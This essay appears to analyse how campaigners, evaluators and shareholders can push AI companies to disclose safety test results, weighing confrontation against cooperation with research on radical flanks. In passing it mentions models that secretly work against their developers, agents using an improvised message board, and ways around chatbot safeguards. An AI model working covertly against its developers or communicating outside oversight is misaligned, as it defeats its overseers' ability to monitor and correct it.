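| Request to an AI company | Is it clear what is missing? | Can outsiders see that it is missing? | Is it cheap to supply? |
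|---|---|---|---|
| A system card on the day of release | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the company has done the tests |
| The names of outside testers | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A report of a serious incident | Partly, where a law defines it | Only if a victim or an employee notices | Often not, because of legal risk |
| An unreported internal test result | No | No | It depends on the result |
| A safety method that rivals could copy | No | Rarely | No, if it helps competitors |

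A missing system card is like a missing trial result because anyone can see that it is overdue, as journalists did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reminders, trackers and official letters should therefore work reasonably well here. But if nobody checks the contents, companies could meet the demand with a thin document, as some trial organisers have. Outsiders would do better to specify which results the card should contain.

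An unreported internal result is much harder to pursue. Medicine has partly solved this problem by registering trials. Organisers put a trial on a public register before they recruit the first patient, and say when they expect to finish. Anyone can then see that a result is overdue without knowing what the trial found. AI has no such register, so outsiders usually learn that a company ran a test only when it publishes the result.

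AI companies could register at least some of their tests in advance. Each entry would name the test, the model and the date the result is due. Results too sensitive to publish could go to a regulator. Registering everything would be impractical because researchers constantly improvise tests. Companies could reasonably start with the tests their own safety frameworks already promise. A company might respond by promising fewer tests, so a law might have to set the minimum. A register also wouldn't cover unexpected findings, such as OpenAI's discovery of agents using an improvised message board.

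Deadlines have a different limitation, which is that the outsider needs to have something to publish. Project Zero can threaten to publish the details of a flaw because it found the flaw itself. Someone who discovers a way around a chatbot's safeguards is in the same position, and so were the auditors of face-analysis systems. But a campaigner who wants a company's internal results has nothing to publish after 90 days except the fact that the company hasn't answered.

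An invited evaluator does have something to publish, but usually needs the company's permission. A contract could adopt the software rule by letting the evaluator publish after 90 days unless the company gives a specific reason for a longer delay. The researchers who wrote to AI companies in September 2026 asked for something similar when they said redactions should be temporary. The right delay might differ for AI, because a company can often patch a program in weeks, while a fault in a model's behavior may require new training, and some faults have no complete fix.

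Shareholders can file proposals at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes, so it is nearly impossible for other shareholders to outvote management as they did at ExxonMobil. In the climate study, even proposals that lost led to more disclosure, but managers may worry less about such proposals when nobody can outvote the founders. At a privately held company, outsiders would first have to persuade one of its investors.

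How much an organisation gains by hiding its results also matters. British universities gained nothing, and most of their overdue results were probably late because of neglect. Goldacre's audit supports this, because universities did worse than drug companies, which have much more money at stake in a bad result. The letters from Parliament are therefore good evidence that pressure can overcome neglect, but weaker evidence that it can overcome deliberate concealment. This evidence applies best to AI companies that haven't got round to publishing a harmless result. A company has far more reason to resist if it fears that a result would delay a product or show a rival how its training works.

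Researchers could test some of these methods directly on AI developers. There are too few large companies for an experiment, but thousands of smaller developers and academic teams release models on sites such as Hugging Face, often with little documentation. Researchers could take the models whose documentation has no safety section, email the developers of a randomly chosen half to ask for one, and compare the two halves six months later. That would show whether a polite request works on people who build AI, though lawyers at a large company such as OpenAI might treat the same request very differently.

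## Do confrontation and cooperation help or hinder each other?

A protest outside an AI company's office might make the company more willing to give evaluators access, or more wary of all its critics. Outsiders who want companies to disclose more disagree about which is more likely.

### Three positions

People who favour confrontation think outsiders have been too kind to the companies. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who began his career in environmental policy, argues this in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He says climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative", while some AI safety advocates still see certain companies as the good guys.

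In 2026 some critics within the AI safety community made a similar complaint about how their colleagues respond to companies' reports on incidents and risks. Many safety researchers have friends at the companies, which the critics say leads them to answer a weak report with thanks and polite questions, often addressed to staff who can't change anything. A researcher who hopes to be invited back also has little freedom to attack the people who invite them. These critics would give companies credit only for giving something up, such as the right to approve evaluators' reports. They accept that pressure could backfire if it fell hardest on the most open companies, and they would ease off as companies took such steps.

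Evaluators who favour cooperation point out that they can check a company's claims against private material that protesters never see. Apollo Research adds that evaluators who work with several developers can build expertise in catching models that secretly work against their developers. A single company has less reason to invest in such expertise because it does little to improve the company's products. But this approach depends on most developers taking part, so evaluators have a reason not to deter them.

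*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little effect on the company's decisions.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects to confrontation for a different reason. He thinks a popular movement would link reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters" and fill the policy debate with misguided proposals. He is mainly concerned with influence on governments, but a company could also use a protester's wild claim to dismiss a careful critic.

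Others want different groups to do different jobs. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of pausing AI development, summarises the argument of Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, that people working inside institutions and people pressing from outside rely on each other, and that fringe groups give moderates more room by making the moderates' demands look modest. In animal campaigning, for example, a food company that refuses to deal with The Humane League may attract the attention of Direct Action Everywhere, whose activists have entered farms at night, taken animals away and filmed the conditions. That risk makes The Humane League's offer look better.

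Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's mix of tactics works because its groups agree on an overall goal. AI's critics, who include screenwriters worried about their jobs, neighbours of data centres, and people who fear extinction, don't agree on one. They might agree more easily on disclosure, since people who want a moratorium and people who want better safeguards can both use the same test results.

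Organisations don't fit neatly into these positions. PauseAI is best known for its protests, but its volunteers also persuaded legislators to write to Google, and some people in the group think lobbying has achieved more than the protests.

### What the research on radical flanks measured

Sociologists call the more militant part of a movement its radical flank. The flank's effect is positive if it increases support for the movement's moderates and negative if it reduces that support. According to Social Change Lab, the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. He found that white donors gave more money to moderate black civil rights organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones appeared. Histories like this are hard to interpret because a group may turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is already attracting more support.

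*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided that problem with two online experiments. In one, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. The researchers chose at random whether the group's aim was moderate or radical, and whether its tactics were peaceful or radical. When the tactics were radical, activists blocked traffic, covered streets and delivery trucks with animal blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment used the same design with 1,656 people who read about climate groups, and its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

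| Average rating | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Support for the first animal group itself (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |

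The moderate group gained a little support in both experiments, apparently because its tactics looked milder next to the radical group's. In the animal experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. A radical aim, such as ending all use of animals for food, didn't significantly increase support for the moderates in either experiment. Radical tactics had no detectable effect on people's views of the wider cause.

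Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that having people read about the two groups within minutes of each other may have exaggerated the contrast. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so they could survey 1,741 people across Britain before the protest began. They reached 1,415 of them again afterwards.

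Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Their support for climate policies didn't grow in the same way, as it probably would have if they had simply followed more climate news. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign who heard about the protest, and asking about both groups in one survey may have sharpened the contrast. They also found weak evidence that people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil.

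Later studies make the effect look less dependable:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran experiments with 485 people in the UK and 455 in the US. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first. In the second it only reduced support for the radicals.
- Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After more coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future, as did comments at left-leaning outlets. Comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. These patterns didn't last over longer periods.

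Researchers also disagree about how radical protest affects support for the cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes such as animal rights. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which people reacted against the activists but didn't become less supportive of climate action. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from showing people a random selection of 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests. Real coverage may do less damage than invented descriptions that focus on the worst behaviour.

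### Would a radical flank make an AI company disclose more?

These studies measured what the public or the media thought of activists, and none measured whether the organisation under attack disclosed anything. Friends of the Earth can use public support to recruit members and influence politicians, but METR needs a company to give it access, and the company has no particular reason to choose the evaluator that the public likes best. Public support for moderate critics could still affect a company indirectly, for example by making a disclosure law more likely. Executives might also find METR easier to talk to after meeting protesters, but nobody has tested whether they do.

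The radical flank in AI also fits the experiments poorly. PauseAI has a radical aim but mostly uses peaceful, lawful tactics, and in the experiments radical aims alone did little to help the moderates. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic in March 2026 to demand that it commit to pausing development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers a nationwide protest in October that called for a freeze and for regulation by Congress. Both demands would transform the industry, but the protesters used moderate tactics.

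A few activists have gone further. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*), which is closer to the tactics in the experiments. But contrast also requires people to know about the radical group. After the M25 protest, 92% of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Few AI protests can have reached nearly that share of the public.

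Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of AI protest in 2025 or 2026. An experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could have people read about either the Washington occupation or a peaceful rally, then ask whether they support a separate group's request for published test results. To learn about companies, they could show the same request to people who handle safety policy at technology firms and ask how they would advise their employer to respond. That advice would be closer to a company's decision than public approval is, though it would still be only a survey answer.

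Violence can injure people, and it could also wipe out any benefit to moderates. Simpson and colleagues expect the positive effect to weaken, or even reverse, if opponents can convince the public that moderates and radicals are one group. This could happen in AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a man linked to an attack in 2026 had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, and its rules forbid illegal activity, but opponents could easily use those messages to link the group to him.

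### Testing the positions on the autumn of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators broad access in September. OpenAI signed much narrower contracts in November. Each position can explain part of what happened.

| Position | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | Companies give ground when alarm is high and take it back when attention fades | Pledges came soon after the attack, and the terms shrank in private talks | Evaluators with access criticised the companies anyway |
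| Cooperate | Access goes to people the company trusts and grows with experience | Apollo and METR had both worked with OpenAI before | Years of cooperation hadn't produced this kind of access before the attack |
| Do both | Threats from some groups make a company turn to moderate ones | Evaluators got contracts while protesters got nothing they had asked for | The attack itself could have caused the alarm without any protesters |

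Each position explains part of what happened. Alarm helps explain why the companies made their offers in September, and trust helps explain which evaluators OpenAI chose. Neither fully explains why the terms shrank. Public attention may have faded, but a chief executive's promise is also easy to make before lawyers have to turn it into a contract, and the companies' worries about trade secrets would have come up in any negotiation.

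The claim that protesters helped the evaluators is the hardest to test. Apollo Research notes that company leaders presented embedded evaluators as the first step in a larger plan to pace AI development. So a company facing demands to stop may have offered inspection as a milder alternative, much as the theory predicts. But the AI companies' own employees had also demanded a slowdown in July's open letter, and companies can ignore protesters more easily than they can replace employees. The street protests around the pledges were small. Five days after Altman's promise, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

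Another explanation, which doesn't involve activists, is that OpenAI wanted to match Anthropic. With so few leading developers to compare, researchers can't easily separate these causes.

OpenAI's response to Apollo's public complaint may be more informative. If OpenAI widens the access, that would suggest evaluators can confront a company and keep working with it. If it replaces Apollo with a quieter organisation when the pilot ends, evaluators who worry that confrontation will lose them access will have evidence for that worry. If it renews every contract on the same terms, the complaint probably made little difference.

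### Who can threaten a company?

A threat works best when the company believes that the critic will carry it out and will stop if the company complies. Suppose that publishing a test result would do a company 4 units of harm, in money or trouble, while a hostile campaign would do 10. A campaign group has an 80% chance of attacking if the company refuses to publish and a 10% chance if it agrees. Publishing then reduces the campaign's expected harm from 8 units to 1. That reduction of 7 is larger than the 4 units of harm from publishing, so the company publishes.

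A second group might also have a 50% chance of attacking the company whether or not it publishes. If two campaigns do twice as much damage as one, the second group doesn't affect the decision, because publishing doesn't reduce the risk from that group. But if a second campaign would add almost no damage, the company mainly cares about the chance of at least one, which is 90% if it refuses to publish and 55% if it agrees. Publishing then reduces the expected damage by only 3.5, so the company keeps the result to itself.

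This example casts doubt on the idea that any militant group helps the moderates. A group that attacks open and secretive companies equally can weaken the incentive to disclose. It helps more if it goes easier on companies that publish, at least on disclosure. It can do this without giving up its larger aims. PauseAI, for instance, could keep calling for a moratorium while saying plainly that one company had published its tests on time and another hadn't. The earlier example leaves out the possibility that militant groups raise public concern or make other critics look reasonable, so it doesn't show that they do harm overall.

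Outsiders who don't need access to a company can most easily threaten it with publicity. A journalist or a campaign group loses little if the company stops answering their emails. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that activists have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". An evaluator that behaved this way couldn't expect to keep its access.

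Evaluators can threaten to leave, or to say that they couldn't check a claim. Either would deny the company the credibility it wanted from them. The threat is stronger if the evaluator has other work and funding, and if its contract lets it explain why it left. So an evaluator should arrange both before starting work, while the company still needs the evaluator's name for the announcement.

Campaigners and evaluators can help each other without secret coordination. Transluce published the conditions of its work at OpenAI before its pilot began. Campaigners can use such a document to ask why OpenAI refused a particular kind of access, while Transluce continues its work. If evaluators passed confidential complaints to campaigners, the company could fairly accuse them of breaking their agreement, and other companies would have a good reason not to invite them.

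### When to go public

A private request is usually the best start, because it lets the company correct a misunderstanding or agree without public embarrassment. The request should go to someone who can make the decision, name the exact information wanted, and set a date for a reply. It also helps to say what will happen then. A campaigner might promise to publish the request and any answer, which is a milder threat than a protest and easier to carry out.

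If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the campaigner can publish the exchange and take it to people whose opinions matter more to the company, such as business customers, investors or legislators. The campaigner should repeat the original request at each further step, because adding new demands teaches the company that agreeing won't end the dispute.

Going public sooner makes sense in some cases. When a company has visibly broken a public promise, for example by not publishing a system card, critics have little to learn from talking to it privately. People in danger may need a warning before a negotiation could finish. Outsiders on a short project also have less time to negotiate privately. Apollo has only four months at OpenAI, so a long private argument about access could use up much of that time.

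Other requests should stay private for longer because publicity could spread a method of attack, or help a company identify the employee who revealed that a test exists. In the second case, the outsider should agree with the employee on what to ask before contacting the company, because even a private question can reveal the source.

### How to credit a company that discloses

Companies have less reason to disclose if they get the same treatment either way, and praising every announcement teaches them that announcements are enough. Mowshowitz tried to avoid both mistakes by welcoming OpenAI's November contracts while making clear that they fell short of Altman's promise. He separately praised OpenAI for releasing data on how well its models had learned to predict text over time.

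The critics who complain of leniency would give a company credit only for acts that disadvantage it, such as publishing an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it. By that standard, Anthropic deserves some credit for its October report on its models' unintended actions, even from people who think it should have told the Philadelphia police sooner.

Credit is most useful when outsiders name the disclosure and say what is still missing. If they say "OpenAI has let Apollo describe the limits of its work, but hasn't given it employee-level access", other companies learn which step earned approval and OpenAI learns what to do next. General praise for being "responsible" gives them neither piece of information, and the company can quote it in an advertisement long after its behaviour has changed.
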